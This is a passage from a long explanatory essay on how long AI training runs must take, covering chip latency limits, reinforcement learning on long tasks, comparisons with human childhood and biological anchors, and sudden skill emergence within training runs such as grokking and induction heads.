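Physics permits much shorter steps. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates how quickly a very large group of chips could complete one. When many chips share the work of a single layer, they must exchange results after each large multiplication, and each exchange takes at least about 9 microseconds. Epoch AI assumes 120 layers with two multiplications each. The program goes through the layers once to make predictions and once in reverse to compute the gradient, so the waiting time per step is at least

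4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds

Llama 3 405B trained on about 16,000 chips for around two months. Its schedule had 1.2 million steps, so each step took about 4.3 seconds on average, a thousand times the minimum.

Epoch AI calls the resulting limit the latency wall. At 4.3 milliseconds a step, a developer could run about 1.8 billion steps in three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch and 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, the largest possible model would have roughly 400 trillion parameters and take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. That is 40,000 times the compute of the hypothetical 145-day run on 100,000 chips.

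If the batch size and number of layers are fixed, the maximum training compute falls with the square of the time available, because the largest possible model and its training data each shrink in proportion to the time. A nine-day limit cuts the maximum to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is still 400 times the compute of the hypothetical run.

Chips become inefficient long before training reaches its maximum speed. To multiply two square matrices of width d, a chip does about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory. Halving the width of the matrices each chip handles therefore cuts its arithmetic eightfold but its data movement only fourfold. As the matrices shrink further, the chips end up spending most of their time moving data. Chips must also send one another their gradients before every update, and intermediate results when they share a model.

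Epoch AI estimates that this decline starts at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run with the technology it studied, or 40 times the compute of the hypothetical run. The largest known model at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to reach the threshold in around three years, but a 400-fold increase would take closer to four at its own growth rate of four to five times a year.

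Batch size affects this threshold more than anything else developers can readily change. In Epoch AI's main estimate, batch size grows with the cube root of model size. With the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues measured, the decline begins at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 150 times the main estimate. Better hardware would also raise the threshold, but latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of chip performance.

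### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Long attempts at tasks can make reinforcement learning much slower than pretraining. Suppose each attempt lasts eight hours and the developer updates the model 1,000 times, each time using attempts by the newest version. The run takes 8,000 hours, or 333 days, even if the updates are instant.

More chips let a model make many attempts at once, whereas a child learns from a single stream of experience. The larger batches may reduce the number of updates. McCandlish and colleagues expected complicated RL tasks to have large noise scales, because games are partly random and it is hard to tell which actions earned a reward. Their Dota agent learned from batches of over a million moments, collected from tens of thousands of games running in parallel. But extra chips do little to shorten a single attempt, because the model must see the result of each action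 before choosing the next.

Eight hours here means elapsed time during the attempt. A task that takes a skilled person eight hours may take a model much less, since it can write code faster. But if the task includes an experiment or a program that runs for eight hours, the model still has to wait for it to finish.

Asynchronous training avoids much of this waiting. One group of chips keeps producing attempts while another updates the model without waiting for every current attempt to finish. Tao and colleagues outline the parts such a system needs, including a learner, a separate system that generates attempts, and a way to copy new parameters from the learner to that system. They haven't measured how well their own software would do this.

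If k updates happen during each eight-hour attempt, 1,000 updates take about 333/k days. In the table, each update is assumed to use 500 finished attempts.

| Updates during one attempt | Time between updates | Time for 1,000 updates | Attempts under way at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 333 days | 500 |
| 8 | 1 hour | 42 days | 4,000 |
| 48 | 10 minutes | 7 days | 24,000 |

The total number of attempts is the same in each row, so the developer saves time by running more of them in parallel. But the model then learns from out-of-date attempts. In the last row, a model that has changed about 48 times learns from the attempts of a much earlier version. An action that was a mistake for the old model might now be part of a good plan, or the new model might never get into the same situation.

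Developers can correct for out-of-date attempts by giving more weight to actions that the current model is more likely to take than the old one was. These weights multiply together across the thousands of actions in an attempt, so a few attempts can dominate an update. Limiting the weights makes learning steadier but less accurate, and throwing away old attempts wastes compute. Developers can also load new parameters partway through an attempt, but the correction is more complicated when several versions of the model produced the same attempt. If the model learns less from out-of-date attempts, it will need more than 1,000 updates, and the saving will be smaller than in the table.

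Generating answers at the same time as the rest of the training work doesn't save much by itself. In the CantoneseLLM v2 run, generating answers took about 87% of the median step, so overlapping it with everything else would shorten that step by at most 13%. Larger savings would require using more chips to generate answers faster, or no longer waiting for the slowest answers.

### How much of today's run length comes from a lack of chips

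As a rough estimate for pretraining, the hypothetical run's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. Schaipp's formula then gives a batch size of 34 million tokens, so the run takes about 1.2 million steps. Over 145 days on 100,000 chips, each step takes about ten seconds.

With a million chips at the same utilisation, each step would take one second and the run would last about two weeks. Serial limits would then account for at most a tenth of the original run, and a lack of chips for the other nine-tenths. Utilisation would probably fall, because each chip would have much less to do in a step, so nine-tenths is likely too high. If utilisation halved, the run would take 29 days, and a lack of chips would still explain four-fifths of the original length.

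A million chips is more than a company could easily spare for one run. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had half that many in total at the start of 2025. Developers also have little reason to train that fast, because the economic models show that a run of several months is often a sensible use of the chips they have.

For pretraining at the present scale, the strong claim that serial steps force months of training therefore looks wrong. The claim is more plausible for abilities that a model can learn only through long attempts in the real world. If each attempt includes a week-long laboratory experiment, and each update must wait for the one before it, 1,000 updates take 19 years. Making 48 updates a week would cut that to 21 weeks, provided the model can still learn from attempts it began about 48 updates earlier.

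## Comparisons with human childhood

People learn largely through long attempts in the real world and take about twenty years to become capable adults. The idea of raising a machine the same way is older than machine learning. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing asked how someone might program a computer to pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

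Turing wanted a faster method, and proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's mind contains so little machinery that the program would be fairly easy to write. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. This was an estimate of work rather than elapsed time, and he noted that the parts of computers in his day already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He also didn't expect the first child machine to be good, so experimenters would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another.

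### From twenty years of childhood to twenty years of training

The argument that a machine needs a long upbringing has three premises:

1. A person needs about twenty years of experience to reach adult ability.
2. A machine with the same ability would need about as much experience.
3. The machine would take about as long as a person to go through that experience.

If all three hold, training takes about twenty years of wall-clock time.

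The first premise is roughly right, but its figure is imprecise. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and that even they didn't spend every minute of those 15 years learning.

Cotra (2020) estimates in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that a person would need about 3,000 years to read the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. GPT-3 therefore needed far more text than any person reads, but its training run went through that text in 15 days, about 70,000 times as fast as a person would.

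Childhood also can't show that twenty years of experience is necessary, only that it is enough for one kind of learner.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra converted childhood into an amount of compute. Her report forecasts when developers will be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her estimates, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation a brain does between birth and the peak of adult ability:

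10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years.

Cotra then raised the estimate about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Babies may also be born with a feel for faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn. In an informal comparison she cites, manufactured things cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She called her choice of a thousand somewhat arbitrary. She then raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP, because she thought some company would already have trained such a system if much less computation were enough. She gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5%.

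Byrnes thinks the thousandfold increase counts the same inefficiency twice, because the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second already translates the brain's activity into operations on a chip. He expects a well-understood algorithm to need less computation than that. For example, one line of code can produce the same steady rhythm as a loop of about 30 neurons. His argument applies to an algorithm that learns the way a brain does, which nobody has yet.

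Developers have since trained many models with a lifetime's worth of compute. Olmo 3's main pretraining run, for example, used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips from earlier sections could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Olmo 3 can't do most of what an educated adult can, so a lifetime's compute isn't enough to match an educated adult with current methods.

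Grok 3 used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 350 lifetimes. That is less than 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the hypothetical cluster about 290 days. But Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, Grok 3's training run was equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, which exceeds her adjusted median. Grok 3 didn't transform the world economy, which counts against the lifetime anchor but doesn't refute it, because Cotra allowed for a long tail of higher requirements and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

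### Effective horizon length

Cotra put more weight on estimates of how much experience a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need. That amount depends on the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model learning to predict the next word, but might take years for one learning to run a company.

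Cotra measures this horizon in subjective seconds. In one subjective second, a model processes as much as a person would in a second, or three to four words if it is reading. Her formula is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of horizons the model must go through. In her worked example, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8.

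The example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. Cotra assumes that the horizon is one hour, since people take hours to get good at a new game. A model with 3 billion parameters would then need about 65 billion horizons. At 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, the total is

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 65 billion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Sixty-five billion hours is more than seven million years of play. If a million copies played at once, each would need to play for 65,000 hours, which takes over seven years at human speed but less than three days at a thousand times that speed. Cotra notes that training with very long horizons would be practical only if the model ran much faster than real time and got just a tiny share of its data from interacting with people.

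She took long horizons seriously because people pick up new skills quickly. Evolution may have produced that ability by selecting among whole lifetimes, and a developer might have to do something similar. But she saw several ways to shorten the horizon. Adults praise children for brushing their teeth, long before the benefit arrives, and human feedback could guide a model in the same way. Skills from short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota agent learned to win games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

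| Cotra's hypothesis | Effective horizon | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | not specified | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-scale network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Brain-scale network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-scale network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome anchor: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
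| Evolution anchor: all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | not specified | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any of these hypotheses predicts.

### How the forecast has held up

Cotra combined these estimates with trends in spending, chips and algorithms, and put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that her main premises held up but that her date now looks about twenty years too late.

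Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, which relied mainly on the same image-recognition study that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022. Epoch AI later put the figure at about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to almost 700-fold.

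The lifetime anchor had little effect on the forecast date, since the retrospective reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the brain-scale network with a horizon of hours to days. The correction mainly concerns how quickly developers gain effective compute, so it doesn't settle how much training an adult's abilities require.

The retrospective also argues that the research group METR has ruled out the shortest horizons by finding that models can now do tasks that take people hours. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a finished model completes half the time, while Cotra's is the amount of experience a model needs for each useful learning signal. Much of current models' training is next-token prediction, which has a very short horizon. Their success on hour-long tasks suggests, if anything, that training with short horizons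 can produce models that do long tasks.

### Thirty years in 140 days

Byrnes estimates how long a lifetime of training might take in real time. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, and that researchers eventually discover it. He bases the training speed on AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar used about 10²³ FLOP over 14 days of training. At that rate, a lifetime of training, at 10²⁴ FLOP, would take 140 days, and the learner would go through about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time.

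The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. The pseudonymous writer gwern puts the training time for the later version of AlphaStar at 44 days. If the 10²³ FLOP figure is for that version, the same method gives 440 days. Newer chips would shorten the run.

AlphaStar's speed also came largely from playing many games at once. bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play during the 14 days. For the later version, gwern quotes a description in which each agent in training played 16,000 matches at the same time. AlphaStar's total compute therefore doesn't show that chips could run a single stream of experience 80 times faster than life.

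A 2015 comparison by the research group AI Impacts implied that the best supercomputers couldn't quite pass signals around as fast as a brain does. If so, training a brain-like AI might take decades. Byrnes replies that most connections in the brain are short, so most signals would stay within one chip. He roughly estimates that traffic between chips would be a few thousand times lower than the comparison assumed. He also argues that the brain must spread its work very widely because its parts are about ten million times slower than a chip's. Even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, they could still run it 100 times faster than real time.

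### Lessons that must come in order

Children learn to count before they learn algebra. If every lesson depended on the one before it, extra copies of a learner wouldn't help, and training would speed up only if each lesson went faster.

In an extreme case, a learner might update itself once for every second of a 32-year life, which makes a billion steps that must run one after another. At Llama 3 405B's average of 4.3 seconds a step, this would take 136 years, a serious obstacle for present systems. At Epoch AI's estimated minimum of 4.3 milliseconds a step, it would take 50 days, or about 500 days with ten updates per second of life.

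But a school curriculum requires much less strict ordering. Suppose an education has 1,000 stages that must come in order, and a model needs 1,000 updates at each stage. That makes a million updates, fewer than in Llama 3's two-month training run. Within a stage, the model can practise on thousands of examples at once.

Language models also seem to benefit little from starting with simple material, as children do. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits training data to about as many words as a child encounters. In its first year, many teams trained their models on simple text before complex text, and most gained little or nothing. The models were small and the tests covered language skills, so the result may not hold for larger models or for subjects like mathematics, where later lessons build more directly on earlier ones.

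### Experience that copies can't share

Developers can merge what copies of a neural network have learned, which no one can do with two children. The copies can share every update, or developers can train them separately for a while and then merge them, as the Olmo 3 team did.

Merging is harder if the copies have changed a lot. Copies of a learner that keeps changing throughout its life, as a brain does, might each store the same knowledge in a different place, and averaging them could then destroy that knowledge. Byrnes's 140-day figure doesn't depend on merging, because he imagines one learner living through thirty years at high speed. If merging works for his hypothetical algorithm, training could be faster still.

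Copies of a model also can't divide up an experience that takes a long time. A hundred copies that each spend a week on a project won't see the problems that appear in the hundredth week. For the model to learn about those problems, at least one copy has to keep working on the project that long, or the model has to learn from records of other people's long projects.

### Practice in the physical world

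Byrnes considers the possibility that a model could reach human ability only by controlling a robot for tens of thousands of hours, handling objects and talking with people. A faster computer wouldn't speed up the physical events in that practice, such as a dropped cup falling. Ten thousand hours of continuous practice takes about 14 months, and 50,000 hours takes nearly six years.

He thinks this is very unlikely. In his view, a model could learn most of what it needs from books, videos and virtual environments, all of which a computer can process faster than real time, and then get a little physical practice. He notes that people who have spent their lives in the real world learn to move around in virtual reality very quickly, and he expects learning to transfer from virtual environments to the real world too.

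A 2026 LessWrong post on sample efficiency describes Dreamer 4, a system that does something similar in Minecraft. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play to predict what would happen in the game, then practised inside its own predictions. It learned to obtain diamonds, which requires a long series of actions, without playing the real game during training. However, Minecraft is much simpler than the physical world, and people had to play for those 2,500 hours first.

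Self-driving cars are a harder test. The post reports that Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles, but the company has also driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver. A developer may therefore collect a lot of physical experience even with good simulation, though the miles need not have come one after another, because a fleet of cars can gather them in parallel.

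### How much experience a machine needs

Even a very fast learner could take a long time if it needed enough experience. AlphaStar began by imitating nearly a million human games, according to Scientific American. DeepMind (2019) reports that this stage alone produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time, which is around gold level for a person. AlphaStar then played against versions of itself. The LessWrong post puts the human games at about 18 years of play and the self-play at 13,300 years, while a person can become competitive in well under a year. Cotra's total is 400,000 years, which may cover a different set of agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that after this training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

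Children also learn from far less language than AI models do. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Olmo 3's main pretraining run covered about 55,000 times as many tokens, and the largest models train on several times more. Models don't need all of this data to learn basic language skills. The winning models in the first BabyLM Challenge did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions of words. But those tests covered grammar and understanding of short texts, and a model that does well on them may still know very little about law or medicine.

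The LessWrong post argues that most of these comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people, whereas a new network starts with random parameters. The post describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise ladders, keys or enemies. A child's words also come with sights, sounds and touch. The post estimates that all of this, counted as tokens, might match or exceed the text used to train the largest models.

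In a comment, Byrnes agrees that earlier life counts but doesn't think it accounts for the whole gap between people and algorithms. He argues that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual environments, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive as well as a person in 30 hours. The post's author thinks there is about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could do it with around two years of varied driving experience. Byrnes also doubts that the extra senses matter so much, because people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent as everyone else, even though nearly all sensory data is visual. Turing made a related point by citing Helen Keller, who got an education despite being deaf and blind.

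Evolution is another form of earlier training, but the genome limits what it can pass on. Cotra puts the genome at about 750 megabytes, while Llama 3 405B's parameters take up roughly a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. Evolution therefore can't have supplied anything like a library of facts, though it could have supplied a good learning method, useful drives such as curiosity, and a rough layout for the brain. If developers had to repeat the whole search that produced these, Cotra's estimate of the computation needed would rise from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. They probably don't have to, because they can design learning methods deliberately and train on text that already contains much of what people have learned.

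Size may also explain part of the gap, since larger neural networks usually need less data to reach a given error. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, while the computer in a current Tesla can hold at most about 32 billion parameters. A model in a car might therefore need far more miles of driving than a person, even if both learned in the same way. The comparison is crude because a connection between neurons isn't equivalent to a parameter.

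A learner that needs less experience won't necessarily finish sooner. Many methods that save data, such as repeating it or practising in imagined situations, use more computation on each example. DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4 with the 272-day run, practised in imagined situations. According to the LessWrong post, Byrnes expects a single gaming GPU to be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. By Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation, even an H100, a data-centre chip, would take about 80 years at 40% utilisation. A gaming GPU could finish in a practical time only if the undiscovered algorithm needs far less computation than Cotra assumed.

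### Which durations childhood limits

Human childhood is most useful as evidence of how much experience a learner needs. Humans reach adult ability with about thirty years of experience, building on whatever evolution supplied. Current models use much more experience, which must be partly due to their algorithms and starting points, and better methods could reduce the amount.

Computers can process recorded or simulated experience quickly, and often in parallel, so the length of human childhood sets no general minimum on the calendar time AI training takes. The twenty years a person takes to grow up are evidence for long training only when a model must learn an ability from one continuous stream of events in real time. Nobody has shown that most expert abilities are like that, although learning to manage a project over several years might be.

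Calendar time depends on first finding a good learner, as Turing expected. Byrnes guesses that after someone discovers a brain-like algorithm, engineers might need three to six years to build fast, reliable tools for it. He thinks one or two full-length training runs could then be enough, along with many smaller experiments. Two runs of 140 days take about nine months, so on his figures the engineering would take several times as long as the training.

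## Learning curves within one training run

Each checkpoint saved during training is a complete working copy of the model, so developers can test it later. To follow a skill through training, researchers run the same test on every checkpoint and plot the scores against the number of training steps.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits what such a curve can show. Pythia, a family of open language models from EleutherAI, has 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, ten between steps 1 and 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A change that takes 900 steps can fall between two checkpoints and look instantaneous.

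The choice of measure also affects the shape of the learning curve, as in the earlier example of a ten-part task. Some researchers therefore track the probability the model gives to the correct answer as well as whether it answers correctly.

### Grokking and the time axis

One of the best-known examples of late learning comes from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 like the hours on a clock. They trained the model on half of the equations and tested it on the other half.

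The model got almost all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, which it could do by memorising them. It improved very little on the test equations for the first 100,000 steps and got nearly all of them right only close to step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking.

The graph from Power and colleagues makes the improvement look more sudden than it was because its time axis is logarithmic, so the distance from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 is the same as from step 100 to step 1,000. A commenter raised this objection under *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, a post that cites grokking as evidence for sudden progress. The commenter estimates that the climb starts about 3% of the way through training, though Power and colleagues' description suggests nearer 10%. Either way, the climb could take up most of the run on a linear axis.

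The researchers also designed the experiment to emphasise the delay. They turned off weight decay, which keeps parameters small and helps models generalise. The model went through its half of the table roughly 11,000 times before it began to do well on the other half, whereas language models usually see most of their data once or a few times. When the model trained on more of the table, its scores on the training and held-out entries rose together.

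*Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on more realistic data, such as film reviews, but the effect was weaker. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments apply to large-scale pretraining.

Some changes look abrupt on an ordinary axis. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They ran the training from five random starting points, generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint and picked out the real words. The average real word was about 1.5 characters long for much of the run, then lengthened to about 2.5. Statistics on how regularly real words appeared changed sharply between epochs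 230 and 250 of 600, or about 3% of the run, but the average error showed no such change.

This only partly answers the objection, because Hong and Hong studied a different system and didn't redraw the grokking curves. Some of their own curves also moved more slowly. The number of different real words grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400, a period covering a quarter of the run.

### Induction heads

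Induction heads, which form in ordinary language models, are better evidence of sudden change. A transformer contains attention heads, components that control how much information each token takes from each earlier token. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that adds information to each token about the one before it.

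Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses the earlier text. This advantage was small until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, more than doubled by 5 billion, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed during this increase. One-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads, never gained much of the ability.

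In the large models, the change came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training, so it was narrow even on an ordinary axis. At Olmo 3's batch size, 2.5 billion tokens is about 300 steps, or half an hour of a run that lasted over six weeks. But the timing may differ in current models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a very simple task, the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the length of text the model takes in at once. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each large model, so they couldn't tell exactly how sharp the change was.

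They then tested whether the wait was necessary by changing the architecture so that a head could directly use information about the previous token. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability and deeper models acquired it earlier, so at least part of the original wait came from the network's design.

### Jumps at random times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such jumps in 50 Pythia training runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and had a different seed, which sets the random starting parameters.

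They tested four simple skills:

- copying the end of a string of numbers that appears twice
- completing a split word, such as "atten-tion", the second time it appears
- continuing a numbered list
- working out that if John and Mary are together and John gives something away, Mary receives it

Each test was a single prompt. The researchers counted a skill as present if the model's top prediction for the next token was correct, and looked for the first checkpoint where this happened.

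The skills arrived abruptly. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run. Because probability is a continuous measure, right-or-wrong scoring can't explain the jump.

The timing varied widely between runs of the same model size. Larger models acquired the skills earlier on average. All ten runs at both 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to copy the string, while some smaller models never did.

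This randomness is somewhat at odds with other work. According to Barez and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that abilities generally appear at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differ substantially. Part of the disagreement may come from testing single prompts. Baherwani and colleagues found that prompts testing the same skill could start to work at different times, even within one run. A benchmark averages over many prompts, which would cancel out much of the randomness, and the skill as a whole would improve more gradually than performance on any one prompt.

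A jump in performance on a task also doesn't show that the model learned a single computation. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that the jump could reflect one reusable computation or several partial ones learned together.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had a skill with the one before it. They ran a prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded the attention pattern of one head. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but forced that head to use the recorded pattern. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 that most increased the probability of the correct answer, leaving out heads that were only learning to put more weight on the first token.

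Copying the patterns of these heads into the earlier checkpoint largely restored the skill, but no single head was enough. In the number-copying task, for example, one head had to pick out the previous token and another had to find what to copy.

So the earlier checkpoint already had most of the necessary parts and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large result more likely. They also went back only one checkpoint, so the experiment can't show how long the other parts had been in place.

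### Whether the models had to wait

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks that have one. In their linear-map task, a model receives 16 random bits and must predict 16 more. Each output bit depends on a different set of three input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The sets stay fixed throughout training, and the model has to discover them.

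There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16. A model that has found two of the three correct bits still predicts no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Finding only some of the bits therefore barely reduces the error, which helps explain why it can stay flat for so long.

The learning curve has long plateaus broken by sharp drops. Each drop occurs when the model learns which inputs determine one output bit (one row of the map). In one case, two heads spread their attention almost evenly at step 2,500 but had concentrated it on the right inputs by step 3,000. Models with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

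The researchers then adjusted every head to favour the correct inputs but left the model to learn the rest of the task. Learning became smooth and almost immediate. The same adjustment also worked on a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

| Task | Without help | With the right attention pattern supplied |
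|---|---|---|
| Linear map, each output depending on 8 of 16 inputs | almost no progress in 10,000 steps | learned in under 1,000 steps |
| Cellular automaton with 512 cells | no progress in 10,000 steps | first progress after about 100 steps |

In these tasks, models spent nearly all of the wait searching for the right inputs. The search gets much harder as the number of possible combinations grows, from 12,870 ways to choose half of 16 inputs to about 600 million ways to choose half of 32. With 32 inputs, models failed to learn almost every version of the linear map within 10,000 steps, except those in which an output depended on one input or on all of them.

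The wait was therefore necessary only for a model that had to find the attention pattern by itself. The researchers could skip the search because they had written the task and knew which pattern it needed. Developers can't do the same for an ability that no model has yet, because nobody knows which attention patterns it needs. Once one model has the ability, developers might be able to copy its patterns into new models, which Baherwani and colleagues suggest as a direction for research.

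Developers can also make the search easier without knowing the answer. Models with more attention heads did better on both artificial tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately. The MLP-Mixer architecture learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer, but did worse on the cellular automaton.

Training models on artificial data first can also help. In a small trial with four seeds, models trained this way learned to complete repeated words earlier but showed no consistent gain at continuing lists.

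It is less clear whether more chips would help. The main cellular automaton experiments used a fixed number of tokens per batch, so they don't show whether a model would learn the pattern in fewer steps with larger batches.

### How sudden steps make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible explanation for why average error falls so smoothly if skills arrive in jumps. It proposes that a model learns a very large number of separate skills, called quanta, each of which is either present or absent. Some are useful all the time and others only rarely, and models learn the most useful ones first.

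The model assumes that the share of predictions that need skill number k is proportional to

k^(−(α+1))

where α is a constant that sets how quickly skills become rarer. If each skill removes the same amount of error from the predictions that need it, the reducible error after n skills is roughly proportional to n^(−α). This is the same kind of smooth formula as a scaling law. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it comes up, because rarer skills give the model fewer chances to learn.

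Suppose α is 1 and the model learns the first skill at step 100. The second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, so the model learns it at step 400. The third is needed a ninth as often as the first, so the model learns it at step 900.

| Skills learned | Step at which the latest one arrives | Reducible error left | Drop caused by the latest skill, relative to the error just before |
|---|---|---|---|
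| 1 | 100 | 39% | 61% |
| 3 | 900 | 17% | 28% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 90,000 | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

When the model learns its hundredth skill, its reducible error falls by only 1%, which is hard to see on a graph, but all of the reducible error on the predictions that need that skill disappears at once. The steps would be even harder to see in real language models. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 for Pythia. With that value, even the most common skill would account for only about 8% of the reducible error at the start, compared with 61% in the example.

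In one experiment, a network had to learn 500 small tasks. Each task was to tell whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even, and some tasks came up much more often than others. The error on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average error fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues mostly compared finished Pythia models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one training run. The error on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Predicting those tokens might require several skills, or learning might be gradual. The researchers acknowledge that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

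The model also treats skills as independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that this model usually underestimates how fast error falls during training, and compares it with a "domino" model in which skills are learned one after another. If many skills depend on earlier ones, their frequency in the data isn't enough to predict when an AI model will learn them.

### Progress before the jump

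A model can change internally while its test score stays flat. According to Barez and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had grokked modular addition and worked out the trigonometric method it had learned. They then devised a measure of how fully that method had formed and applied it to earlier checkpoints. The method had grown gradually during the plateau, alongside the memorised answers. The test score jumped when the method was complete and the network lost the parts that stored the memorised answers.

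*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found a similar build-up in models that went through their training data only once. At first the models did poorly on both training and test examples, so they weren't relying on memorised answers. They gradually developed useful internal features before suddenly mastering the whole task.

Barez and colleagues also report cases involving language. In one, attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge quickly improved. In another, attention patterns that follow sentence structure appeared before scores rose on a grammar test. But those patterns formed during a sharp drop in error, so the early sign was itself fairly sudden. In the linear-map task, attention changed in the same short window as the error, so monitoring attention would have given little warning.

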